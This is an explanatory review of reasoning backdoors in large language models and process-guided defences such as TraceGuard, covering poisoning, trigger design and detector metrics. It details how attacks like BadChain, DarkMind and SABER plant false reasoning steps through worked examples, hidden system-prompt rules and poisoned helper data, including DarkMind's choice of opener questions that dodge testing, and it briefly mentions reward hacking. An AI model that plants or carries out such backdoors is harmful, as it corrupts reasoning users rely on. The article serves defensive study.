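# Reasoning backdoors in large language models and process-guided defences against them

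## How models learn to reason in text, and what a backdoor is

A reasoning backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other AI assistants. The rule does nothing until a certain condition appears, and then it corrupts the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before answering. Process-guided defences check each step of that reasoning for corruption, while other defences check only the question or the final answer. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors to research on image recognition in 2017. Backdoors aimed at written reasoning came later, once models had begun to write out their reasoning and people had begun to rely on it.

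### From predicting text to writing out steps

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its units act on one another, and training consists of adjusting them. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training pushes down as

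−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. The sum is large when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that in fact came next, so pushing it down makes the predictions fit the text. Developers first do this on an enormous and varied body of material (pre-training), which yields a base model, and then refine the base model for particular uses with much smaller sets of data (post-training, or fine-tuning). Backdoor attacks often aim at fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

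A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle whose clues involve darkness, morning, grinding and drowning. The model without reasoning immediately answered "a sugar cube", then explained the clues away by saying that a sugar cube looks dark once it sits in coffee. The reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the correct answer, a coffee bean.

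The first reply shows that an explanation written after the answer can be fluent and wrong. The second gives a reason that makes little sense for why the pencil and the candle fit well, then picks the coffee bean anyway in the next line. A trace can contain a bad step and still end in the right answer, so a test that marks only answers will miss some bad steps.

*TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one process-guided defence, represents the sequence as x → Z → y, where x is a question, Z is a trace made up of separate steps, and y is an answer. The arrows stand for the assumption users tend to make that the answer comes from the trace. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace reflects what produced the answer.

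### Teaching a model to reason

The method that needs the fewest resources, in-context learning, does not change the model's weights. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt (the text that the model receives), followed by the real question, and the model continues the pattern. If the examples contain intermediate steps, the model writes steps too. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) notes that simply telling the model to think step by step can also produce them. The examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt.

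Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. Developers train a model further on records that each hold a question, a written trace and an answer, and the model learns to imitate the traces. They can update every weight or, to save computing power, leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on called an adapter. A small dataset can be enough. *S1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on s1K, a set of about 1,000 traces. Combined with a method for lengthening or cutting short its reasoning during use, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%.

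The traces often come from another model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the output of a stronger "teacher". Public collections of such traces now rival companies' own. The *OpenThoughts* project, for example, used one to train a model that matched a DeepSeek model of the same size on standard reasoning tests.

Reinforcement learning needs no traces to copy. The model attempts a question several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI tried this on its own, without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand, in a model it named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its rule gave credit for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between the proper markers. Each attempt then counted relative to the others on the same question:

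Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts a sum four times and only the first attempt is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the correct attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over the whole run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

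The rule put no constraint on the content of the reasoning, so an attempt that reached the right answer through a faulty step received the same reward as one in which every step was sound. DeepSeek-AI left the steps ungraded because, in large training runs, models tend to find ways to get higher scores from a neural network grader without doing the task better, a problem known as reward hacking.

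The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats these checkable rewards as an advance on human feedback because they need no human judges. But they work only where a program can check the result. For essays or advice, developers use preference training. Judges compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will favour, and reinforcement learning uses its predictions as the reward. When the judges are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the compared pairs.

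Most developers mix these methods. The finished DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational traces, then reinforcement learning, then more fine-tuning, then a last round of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek added preference rewards only in that last round, once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Helpfulness scores were based only on the final summary. A separate safety score did cover the trace, but it was based on examples labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and didn't measure whether one step followed from another.

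### Ordinary backdoors

A developer might train a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker who can edit the training data could insert a rare string of letters, called the trigger, into some of the reviews and label all of those reviews negative. This tampering is called poisoning. If the developer unknowingly trains on the altered data, the model will classify ordinary reviews correctly but label any review containing the trigger negative, even if it praises the film.

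In the formulation that Zhao and colleagues give, training on the mixture pushes down a sum of two errors:

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y′)

Here f is the model, x is a clean review with true label y, x′ is a review containing the trigger, y′ is the label the attacker wants, and L measures how far the model's output is from the label. The first term trains the model to label clean reviews correctly, and the second trains it to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present. A model can do both because the trigger rarely appears in ordinary text.

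This is also why normal testing misses the backdoor. Testers run the model on reviews it has not seen before and count the correct labels. None of those reviews contains the trigger, so the backdoor has no effect and the score looks like that of an untouched model. Guessing the trigger is a poor option because there are nearly 12 million strings of just five letters, and the trigger need not be a string. Attackers have also used whole sentences, a style of writing and particular grammatical structures.

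Reading the training data is more promising, at least in this example, because an enthusiastic review with a negative label looks wrong to anyone who reads it. Attackers can avoid this with a clean-label attack, in which every label stays correct and the harmful content is elsewhere in the record. Reasoning data gives them plenty of room to hide it, because each record contains a long trace between the question and the answer.

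### Where an attacker gets in

Most organisations lack the computing power to train a model from scratch, so they download someone else's or pay another firm to train one. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the reasoning model is wholly untrusted, whether it came from a public repository, is accessed through a company's interface or was trained on data of unknown origin.

How much a defender can inspect depends on how the backdoor is introduced. Someone who fine-tunes on a shared dataset can at least read it. Someone who downloads a finished model receives billions of numbers and has to trust the training data without seeing it. A fine-tuning service controls both the data and the weights, and its customer may see neither. The last route, the system prompt, involves no training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before whatever the user types, and many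 customised assistants are just an existing model with such a prompt attached. Whoever writes or alters the prompt can add a hidden rule, and the user normally never sees the text.

In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) regard attacks through the prompt as less practical because the attacker has to interfere while the model is in use. This is a fair objection to tampering with each user's questions one by one, but a weaker one to corrupting a system prompt, which the attacker needs to do only once. The paper's own attack enters through a shared dataset and alters only the reasoning traces. To show how widely such data spreads, the paper lists monthly downloads for six reasoning datasets on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data. Several of those counts have since risen considerably.

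| Dataset | Monthly downloads in Chaudhari and colleagues | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | 76,000 | 111,000 (August 2026) |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 14,000 | 59,200 (August 2026) |
| OpenMathReasoning | 12,000 | 14,100 (May 2026) |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 7,000 | 15,700 (June 2026) |
| Medical-O1-SFT | 6,000 | 10,500 (July 2026) |
| s1K | 2,000 | – |

The later counts come from collection pages on the site: open-thoughts' *OpenThinker* for the first dataset, binbindev's *dataset* for the second, Hugging Face's *Datasets Wrapped 2025* for the third, and two Hugging Face lists for the Bespoke and medical sets. The counts fluctuate widely. OpenR1-Math-220k's was only 15,100 at the start of May 2026, according to open-r1's *OpenR1-Math* page, and had almost quadrupled by August. OpenThoughts-114k's fell from 119,000 in late May to 92,200 in mid-June before recovering.

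Download counts also don't measure how many people use a dataset. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that the site counts everything one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download. A script that fetches the same data every night would therefore add about thirty to the monthly figure. The number of models trained on a dataset is a better sign of its reach. *Datasets Wrapped 2025* notes that developers had trained more than 230 models on OpenThoughts-114k. Poisoned traces in a dataset like that could reach many models whose developers had never heard of the attacker.

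Checking such a dataset by eye is almost impossible. OpenThoughts-114k has about 228,000 rows, and traces in these collections are often thousands of tokens long. Even at 2,000 tokens each, one person reading full-time at an ordinary pace would need more than ten years to read them all, without checking any of the mathematics.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Two measures show how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the backdoored model gets right, and an attacker wants it to stay as high as it was before the backdoor was planted.

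Suppose testers give a backdoored model 100 questions with the trigger and 900 without. The attacker's false step appears in 80 of the 100 triggered traces, but only 65 of the triggered questions end in the attacker's answer, because the model sometimes recovers from the false step. The attack success rate is 80% if researchers count traces and 65% if they count final answers, so a reported rate means little unless the reader knows which they counted. If the model correctly answers 810 of the 900 questions without the trigger, its clean accuracy is 90%.

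Now a detector checks all 1,000 traces, of which 80 are corrupted and 920 are clean. It flags 72 of the corrupted traces and mistakenly flags 46 of the clean ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of corrupted traces that the detector flags | 72 / 80 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of clean traces that it flags | 46 / 920 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged traces that really are corrupted | 72 / 118 = 61% |
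| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 73% |

F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. It also depends heavily on how common the attack is. If the same detector, with its 90% recall and 5% false positive rate, checks 100,000 traces of which only 100 are corrupted, as might happen in everyday use, it catches 90 of the corrupted traces and wrongly flags 4,995 clean ones. Precision drops below 2%, and F1 to about 3%. A high F1 from a laboratory test in which a large share of the traces are corrupted is therefore a poor guide to the number of false alarms in everyday use, and the false positive rate is more useful for that purpose.

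Work on step-by-step checking also applies F1 at different scales. Guo and colleagues use Process F1 to measure how well a detector labels individual steps as supported or unsupported, and Point-of-Fracture F1 to measure how well it finds the first step that does not follow from what came before. Their Detection F1 measures verdicts on whole traces, averaging the scores for corrupted and clean traces. It is unusually strict because a verdict counts as correct only if the detector has also labelled every step correctly. If a detector rightly calls a seven-step trace corrupted and finds the step where it goes wrong, but mislabels one of the other six, it gets no credit for that trace under Detection F1.

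## What counts as a reasoning backdoor

Guo and colleagues base their definition of a reasoning backdoor on a rule for deciding whether a reasoning step is supported. The definition excludes several attacks that other researchers call reasoning backdoors.

### The definition

The trace Z, which comes between the question x and the answer y, has T steps, and zₜ is the step at position t. A step is supported if it follows from the question and the steps before it, which Guo and colleagues write as a probability:

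zₜ is supported if P(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ≥ δ

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of the step given the question and everything written so far. A step whose probability falls below the cut-off δ (delta) is unsupported, meaning that it contains a gap in the logic or relies on an arbitrary rule of thumb.

The trigger, τ (tau), comes in next. A trace is backdoored if it contains a step zₖ that meets two conditions:

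zₖ is unsupported, and P(zₖ | x, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, τ) ≈ 1

The step zₖ does not follow from anything before it, but the model is almost certain to write it when the trigger is present. Guo and colleagues call this step the point of fracture.

The definition only works if the first probability comes from an ideal judge of whether a step follows logically, and the second from the model under suspicion. A trigger often sits in the question or in an earlier step, so "given x and the steps so far" already includes it. If both probabilities came from the backdoored model, the planted step would therefore have a probability near 1 in the first formula too, and would count as supported. Guo and colleagues seem to intend two separate sources, since they call δ an "oracle" threshold (an oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary source of correct answers) and describe the attacker's goal as a step that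 is probable but logically invalid. Nobody has an ideal judge in practice, so a verifier, a separate model that judges the trace, has to stand in for it.

The second condition also doesn't compare the step's probability with and without the trigger. Suppose a model always gets 7 × 8 wrong, whatever else is in the question. The wrong step is unsupported and almost certain when the trigger is present, so the trace meets the definition even though the trigger has nothing to do with the mistake. An obvious fix is to require that the step be unlikely when the trigger is absent. The "≈ 1" is probably too strict as well. If an attack puts a false step into 80% of triggered traces, the step's probability is about 0.8, and most people would still call the attack a backdoor.

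Guo and colleagues label a step unsupported if it depends on an earlier faulty step, even when the later step is correct in itself. In one of their examples, Lizette has 813 stamps, which is 125 more than Minerva has, and the question asks for Minerva's total. The trace correctly sets up 813 = M + 125, but then adds 125 to 813 instead of subtracting it. The last step calculates that 813 + 125 is 938, which is correct arithmetic, but Minerva has 688 stamps. Read literally, the definition would count that last step as supported, because it follows from the step before it. A checker would then approve the line that gives the wrong answer. Under the labelling rule, a single mistake can make twenty steps in a long trace unsupported, so the point of fracture has to be the first unsupported step.

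### One sum in six versions

Suppose 12 bags hold 8 apples each and someone removes 6 apples. A sound trace contains the steps 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 6 = 90, followed by the answer 90. In the first five versions below, a trigger is present and the model behaves as an attacker wants, while the last shows an ordinary mistake with no trigger.

| Version | Trace | Answer | Does the definition cover it? |
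|---|---|---|---|
| Added step | 96, then 90, then 90 × 1.5 = 135 | 135 | Yes |
| No reasoning | None | 90 | No |
| Over-long reasoning | 96, then 90, then dozens of correct re-checks | 90 | No |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer | 96, then 90 | 135 | Only if the answer counts as a step |
| Corrupted reasoning, right answer | 96, then 90, then 90 × 1.5 = 135 | 90 | Yes |
| Honest slip | 12 × 8 = 86, then 80 | 80 | No |

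The added step is the clearest case. Nothing in the question calls for multiplying by 1.5, so the reasoning goes wrong at that step. The answer still follows from the trace, so comparing the two does not expose the error. *Critical-CoT* (2026) trains models to refuse malicious reasoning steps in attacks of this sort, where the answer remains plausible and consistent with the poisoned reasoning.

The definition doesn't cover missing or over-long reasoning because neither contains an unsupported step. A verifier has no steps to label if the model writes no reasoning, and if the model checks 96 − 6 forty times, every check is correct. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that waste computing time. In computer security terms, these attacks damage availability (whether people can use a system at reasonable cost), while TraceGuard protects integrity (whether the system's reasoning is sound).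 Hu and colleagues count both missing and over-long reasoning as reasoning backdoors. They also point out that the usual measures miss over-long reasoning. If the answers stay correct, clean accuracy remains high and the attack success rate, measured by answers, is close to zero.

It's harder to say whether the definition covers sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Formally it doesn't, because y is not one of the steps in Z. But in Guo and colleagues' worked examples, the trace often ends with a line stating the answer, and the verifier labels that line like any other. If the apple trace ended with "so the answer is 135", that line would be the point of fracture, because it doesn't follow from 90. Whether the definition covers such a case therefore depends on whether the final line counts as part of the trace. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) presents an attack that pairs sound reasoning with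 a wrong answer, and acknowledges that checking whether the two agree could, in theory, expose it.

The definition puts no condition on the final answer y, so corrupted reasoning counts as a backdoor even when the answer is right. Researchers will record such an attack as a success only if they evaluate the reasoning traces rather than the answers. The attack can still cause harm, because people also use traces for purposes such as training smaller models.

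A model might also notice the false step and withdraw it. Suppose the trace continues, "the question doesn't mention 1.5, so the total is still 90." The trace is still backdoored under the definition, because it contains an unsupported step that the trigger made almost certain. That is the right result for someone looking for evidence of tampering, but it amounts to a false alarm for someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

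### Telling a planted fault from a mistake

In the honest slip, the step 12 × 8 = 86 is unsupported, but no trigger caused it. A verifier receives the question and the trace, so it can check whether each step follows. It can't check the other half of the definition, which is how the model behaves with and without the trigger, because a single trace shows only one of those cases. An attacker could plant the same wrong multiplication, and the verifier would receive the same text.

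Guo and colleagues present the stamp problem as a backdoor attack, but adding instead of subtracting is also a common mistake in problems about who has more. The example therefore gives little evidence to distinguish an attack from a mistake. Their verifier learns to return the verdict "backdoor" for any trace with an unsupported step. They made its training data from sound traces and planted faults, with no separate class for honest mistakes, so the verdict means only that the reasoning is unsound. Elsewhere in the paper they call their target "reasoning-integrity violations", which more accurately describes what the verifier can find.

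The distinction between ordinary errors and backdoored reasoning would matter even if the verifier were perfect. If a model makes ordinary errors in 3% of its traces and a backdoor corrupts another 0.1%, only about 3% of the traces that a perfect verifier flags will come from the backdoor. An operator who only wants to keep bad reasoning away from users can block every flagged trace without knowing its cause. Someone deciding whether to discard the model or accuse its supplier needs much more evidence than a flag.

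The extra evidence has to come from other runs of the model. An investigator could change one part of the question at a time and see whether the fault appears or disappears, or collect many flagged traces and look for a fault that recurs. Ordinary mistakes should be scattered across steps and topics, so the same fault recurring under the same condition would suggest a planted rule.

Even a recurring fault would not prove that a model is backdoored, as another of Guo and colleagues' examples shows. Worker A could finish a project alone in 10 days and worker B in 30. They start together, but A quits 10 days before the end. The trigger is that A quits. In the trace, the model correctly notes that A works 10 days fewer than B, but then applies their combined rate to the whole job, gets 7.5 days, and "rounds up" to 12 because 12 is one of the options. The right answer is 15. A model that was just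 bad at problems in which someone leaves early might make a similar mistake every time and do well on other problems. It would meet the definition, with the early departure as τ, even after the repair that requires the fault to be rare without the trigger. It would differ from a backdoored model in that nobody planted the fault, which someone would have to establish from the training data or the records of who supplied the model.

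### Two ways of sorting the attacks

Hu and colleagues sort reasoning backdoors by how the model comes to misbehave, taking the model's viewpoint instead of the attacker's. In an associative attack, a trigger leads directly to an output or behaviour, bypassing the model's reasoning. In a passive attack, the model follows a rule or instruction that the attacker has embedded. In an active attack, the model picks up a flawed pattern from corrupted worked examples supplied by the attacker and applies it to new questions.

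The apple sum could go wrong in either of the last two ways. In a passive attack, a hidden instruction might tell the model to multiply certain totals by 1.5. In an active attack, the prompt might contain several solved sums that all end with an unexplained multiplication by 1.5. Both attacks could produce the same trace, word for word, so a verifier that reads only the trace could not tell them apart.

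Guo and colleagues sort attacks into families by what produces the first unsupported step, and illustrate each with an imagined case. In a fallacy injection, a phrase in the input triggers a false step. For example, a software company might buy a system prompt with a hidden rule that makes its coding assistant skip security checks whenever a certain variable name appears. The trace would include the claim that the checks are unnecessary because the code runs behind a trusted firewall.

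In a latent attack, the input contains no obvious trigger, and the backdoor activates when the reasoning reaches a certain state. Guo and colleagues imagine a contract-analysis model that does well on public tests but invents a legal precedent when it reviews a contract involving the attacker's shell company. In a post-hoc attack, the model reaches a conclusion first and then generates a trace to justify it. A screening system might reject applicants from a particular group and cite invented gaps in their employment histories as the reason. A verifier with access to the application can check for these gaps, find none, and mark the step as unsupported.

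The two classifications match only in part:

| Class in Hu and colleagues | How the attack works | Nearest family in Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | The model skips its reasoning | None |
| Associative | The trigger forces an answer | Post-hoc, if the model also writes a trace to justify it |
| Passive | A hidden instruction in the prompt adds a false step | Fallacy injection |
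| Passive | Altered weights corrupt the reasoning from within | Latent |
| Passive | The model writes far too many sound steps | None |
| Active | Corrupted worked examples teach a false step | Fallacy injection |
| Active | The model receives a wrong answer before it reasons | Post-hoc |

Fallacy injection covers both passive and active attacks because Guo and colleagues focus on the phrase that triggers the false step, which can appear in either an instruction or a set of examples. BadChain, which corrupts the worked examples in a prompt, is an active attack in Hu and colleagues' classification and a fallacy injection in Guo and colleagues'. The survey's distinction between passive and active attacks is more useful to someone inspecting prompts, who can look for a suspicious instruction when checking for a passive attack but has to check the reasoning in every example when checking for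 an active one.

The latent family is less clear. *ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that fits it well, since it responds to the model's internal state during reasoning and disrupts selected steps. Hu and colleagues classify the same attack as passive because the model is obeying rules built into its altered weights. Guo and colleagues say that a latent trigger is entirely absent from the user's input, but in their own examples the trigger is present. The name of the shell company is in the contract, and A's early departure is in the question. These triggers look like ordinary content, so a filter searching for odd phrases would miss them.

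DarkMind, an earlier attack by two of TraceGuard's authors, is also hard to place in the survey's classification. Guo and colleagues treat it as latent. Hu and colleagues class it as passive but say it embeds its triggers through in-context examples, which fits their own definition of an active attack. Whether a model is following a rule or generalising from examples depends on what happens inside it, and researchers usually have to infer this from the attacker's setup. That setup can be ambiguous, because an example that states a rule clearly enough is hard to tell from an instruction.

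Post-hoc attacks raise a different problem, because they are defined by the order in which the model decides and explains, and a verifier can rarely observe that order. The contract model could be post-hoc as well as latent if it decided to uphold the contract before inventing the precedent. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, models also justify conclusions after the fact without any attacker. Without a trigger, this is a failure of faithfulness and not a backdoor. One of their examples asks where someone would keep paper files they are working on. The trace begins with a plan to aim for the answer "computers" and then justify it, and the worked solution labels that step supported because it is only a plan. The point of fracture comes three steps later, with the assumption that people usually scan paper files. An attacker would be unlikely to leave the plan in the text, and without it the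 example would look like an ordinary bad guess.

The active class has the opposite problem, since it includes attacks that are hard to call backdoors. Hu and colleagues include a method that questions a model step by step to make it reveal knowledge its developers had tried to erase, as well as attacks that interfere while the model reasons, inserting a small error early on and letting it spread. Neither depends on a planted rule that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The survey's heading is therefore closer to attacks that exploit reasoning, while Guo and colleagues' definition is closer to attacks that leave a faulty step in the trace.

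Neither classification separates attacks by how they enter the model. Passive attacks include both instructions in a system prompt and rules trained into the weights. A defender who controls the prompt can read and delete the instructions, but removing a rule from the weights requires changing the model, and the defender may not know what the rule is.

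## Backdoors planted through the prompt

Attacks through the prompt do not change a model's weights. They require few resources and work on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot obtain.

### BadChain and the extra step

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack of this kind and tests it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM2 and Llama2, all since superseded. These models wrote reasoning traces because the worked examples in the prompt contained them, not because developers had trained the models specifically to reason in steps.

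An ordinary worked example has a question q, steps z₁ to z_T and an answer a. BadChain leaves some examples alone and changes others:

(q, z₁, …, z_T, a) → (q + τ, z₁, …, z_T, z\*, a\*)

Here τ is the trigger, z\* is an extra step and a\* is the wrong answer that follows from it. The original steps stay correct, so the reasoning first goes wrong at z\*. The unaltered examples demonstrate normal solutions, and the altered ones demonstrate adding the extra step when the trigger is present. The attacker then inserts the trigger into the user's question, and the model copies the extra step. For grade-school mathematics on GPT-4, four of the eight examples contained this step.

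The extra step is essential. Xiang and colleagues also tried two versions of an earlier attack that changed the questions and answers in the examples but added no step to connect them. Neither version succeeded more than 18.3% of the time on any model or task. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain the BadChain trigger, it usually linked the trigger to the added operation. When the examples lacked the extra step, it replied that the trigger had no significant role.

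A BadChain attacker has to control both the examples and the question. Xiang and colleagues suggest this could happen if the user hires a dishonest prompt-writing service or if someone intercepts messages on their way to the chatbot.

The six benchmarks cover mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and ASDiv), multiple-choice common-sense questions (CSQA), true-or-false questions that need several facts (StrategyQA), and joining the last letters of words (Letter). The planted step multiplied a numerical answer by a fixed factor, shifted a multiple-choice answer forward by one letter, or reversed the answer in the other two tasks.

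On GPT-4, the planted step appeared in 97.0% of triggered traces, averaged across all six benchmarks, two kinds of trigger and two ways of running the model. The success rate is lower when measured by final answers. The accuracy and answer columns below are averages of the paper's task-by-task results.

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | Attack success in the trace | Attack success in the answer |
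|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 85.1% | 64% |
| PaLM2 | 66% | 87.1% | 56% |
| Llama2 | 58% | 76.6% | 38% |

The two success rates differ because the attacker's answer is a changed version of the correct one. In the apple sum, a model that mistakenly gets 80 instead of 90 can still write the planted multiplication by 1.5, but it will reach 120 instead of the attacker's 135. On MATH, Llama2 wrote the planted step in 82% to 89% of triggered traces but gave the attacker's answer in only 5% to 7%.

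BadChain is also fragile. The examples had the trigger at the end of the question. When Xiang and colleagues moved it to the middle of the user's question, the attack's success rate in GPT-4's traces on GSM8K fell from 97% to 6%. On StrategyQA, the move made no difference. Hu and colleagues add that attacks of this type transfer poorly between models and tasks, and that someone who inspects the prompt may well find the false steps.

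### DarkMind and triggers inside the trace

An attacker can plant a more lasting backdoor in the instructions of a customised assistant. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes an earlier attack of this kind, in which the attacker hides an instruction to give a certain label to any text that contains a trigger word. The attacker no longer has to alter the examples, but the trigger still has to appear in the user's input.

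*DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the rule depend on the model's own reasoning. The attacker is a developer who publishes an assistant on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store. A hidden instruction could make the model alter a number whenever its reasoning contains an addition, so an ordinary question that involves adding two numbers would activate the backdoor. The developer needs no access to the weights, the training data or the user's messages.

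Some DarkMind triggers act immediately. The model changes the step in which the trigger condition appears, and later steps build on the false result. Other triggers act only after the model has finished a sound reasoning trace. The model then checks whether the condition appeared in the trace and, if it did, adds false steps at the end. The first false step can therefore appear almost anywhere. In a test of an immediate trigger on 125 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o's traces met the condition 102 times, and the backdoor took effect 75 times. It took effect half the time in the first two steps and 93% of the time in later steps.

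The attacker never has to alter the question, but loses control over when the backdoor activates. Addition is so common in school mathematics that a rule triggered by it would activate often, and an ordinary mathematics test of the finished assistant should reveal it. A quick trial might not, because DarkMind also selects the suggested opening questions shown to new users, choosing ones unlikely to activate the rule. The condition appeared in the reasoning for 23% of randomly chosen openers but only 4% of the selected ones, so inspectors should test the assistant with their own questions.

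Guo and colleagues tested DarkMind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1 (an early OpenAI reasoning model), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3. They used BadChain's six benchmarks and two more mathematics sets. On the five mathematics sets, attack success in the answer averaged between 71.4% and 87.5% across models and triggers.

Those averages are hard to interpret because, for two of the three mathematics triggers, any wrong answer counts as a success, including the model's own mistakes. GPT-3.5 gets 58% of the questions in one set wrong without an attack. Llama 3 gets 78% of MATH questions wrong without an attack, yet one of these triggers has a success rate of only 50% there. An attack designed to cause errors should not reduce them, so the two figures probably come from different questions or ways of counting. The third trigger is easier to interpret because it aims for a particular wrong answer. Measured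 by the models' answers on GSM8K, it succeeded 79.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, 92.5% on GPT-4o and 100% on o1.

In a direct comparison, DarkMind produced the attacker's answer 96% of the time and BadChain about 10% of the time on mathematics and common sense. But BadChain had only one worked example instead of its usual several, and a single example can't show the model how to behave both with and without the trigger. Guo and colleagues compared the 10% with BadChain's original 97%, which counts reasoning traces rather than answers. The original figure for answers is about 83%, so the drop is still large.

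In a second comparison, on StrategyQA, DarkMind scored 93% and BadChain 52%. The attack's goal was to make the model answer "false". If about half the correct answers are "false", a model with no backdoor would also score roughly 52%.

DarkMind's main experiments use no worked examples, and adding one or three changed the results by less than four percentage points on average. DarkMind therefore works through an instruction, which supports classifying it as a passive attack.

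### SABER and the helper model

*SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on code generation that poisons the training data of a small helper model, although Chaudhari and colleagues list it among attacks that need poisoned examples while the model is in use. The helper writes a plan in words, and a separate coding model receives the plan in its prompt and writes the program. The attack changes the helper's weights but not the coding model's. In one of the paper's examples, the corrupted plan reverses a comparison, so a function meant to find the largest number in a list finds the smallest.

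With 6% of the helper's training examples poisoned, the attacker's plan appeared in the helper's reasoning in 80.95% of triggered cases on one test set and 72.73% on another. These rates don't measure how often the plan reached the finished code. They match 17 of 21 cases and 16 of 22, so SABER's lead of 4.76 percentage points over the next-best attack on the first set is a single case. The coding models remained useful with the poisoned helper. One version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 79.9% of a standard set of programming problems with it, compared with 82.9% with a clean helper.

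| Attack | What the attacker controls | Where the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| BadChain | Worked examples and the user's question | The user's question |
| Earlier instruction attack | The assistant's instructions | The user's input |
| DarkMind | The assistant's instructions | The model's trace |
| SABER | The helper's training data | The programmer's request |

Reading the assistant's full prompt could expose any of the first three attacks. It would not expose SABER's poisoned training data, but the corrupted plan is visible in what the helper passes on.

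### Are stronger reasoners easier to attack?

Xiang and colleagues concluded that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. If so, progress in reasoning would make this problem worse. Hu and colleagues repeat the claim, and the DarkMind paper gives it as one reason for developing a new attack. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes a similar finding to *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes more cautiously from the same benchmark that larger models might be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. Size is not the same as reasoning ability, however, and much of the apparent agreement comes from papers citing earlier work.

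The original evidence is weaker than the claim suggests. The four models in the BadChain table rank in the same order by how often they give the attacker's answer as by ordinary accuracy. This is largely because a model has to solve the problem correctly before the planted step can turn the solution into the attacker's answer. The rate of attacker's answers should therefore be close to the rate at which the planted step appears in the trace, multiplied by accuracy. This estimate is 86% for GPT-4, 65% for GPT-3.5, 58% for PaLM2 and 44% for Llama2, fairly close to the observed 83%, 64%, 56% and 38%.

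How often the planted step appears in the trace is the better test, and by that measure the models do not rank in order of accuracy. PaLM2 is less accurate than GPT-3.5, yet its success rate was slightly higher. Llama2 comes last mainly because of the Letter task, where its success rate was below 41%. Without that task, Llama2 and GPT-3.5 tie at about 84%, although GPT-3.5 is much more accurate. Only GPT-4 had a clearly higher rate, and it differed from the others in many ways besides reasoning ability.

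Xiang and colleagues also adjusted the attack for each model. For one trigger on GSM8K, they poisoned all eight examples for GPT-3.5 but only four for GPT-4. This makes the models harder to compare, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 copied the planted step more often, since its prompt contained fewer poisoned examples.

Their second piece of evidence is that BadChain usually did better when a model wrote ten traces and took a majority vote, a method that improves reasoning. Success in the trace was at least as high with voting in 41 of 48 comparisons. But voting strengthens whatever a model already does most of the time, so it can raise the success rate without making the model more susceptible. If a planted step appears in 80% of single runs, and the runs are independent, it will appear in most of ten runs about 97% of the time.

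A simpler explanation is that stronger models are better at picking up rules from examples. BadChain depends on the model learning from examples that a trigger goes with an extra step, then applying that pattern to a new question. A model that does this well will copy a harmful rule as readily as a useful one. Models that are better at this are often better at reasoning too, so comparing different models can't easily separate the two abilities.

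In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran BadChain on a wider set of models and also concluded that stronger reasoners are more vulnerable. Averaged over five tasks and counted in the trace, the attack's success rate rises with model size across three Vicuna models, from 35% to 47% to 53%, and is highest on GPT-4o, at 73%. The Vicuna comparison is useful because the models belong to the same family.

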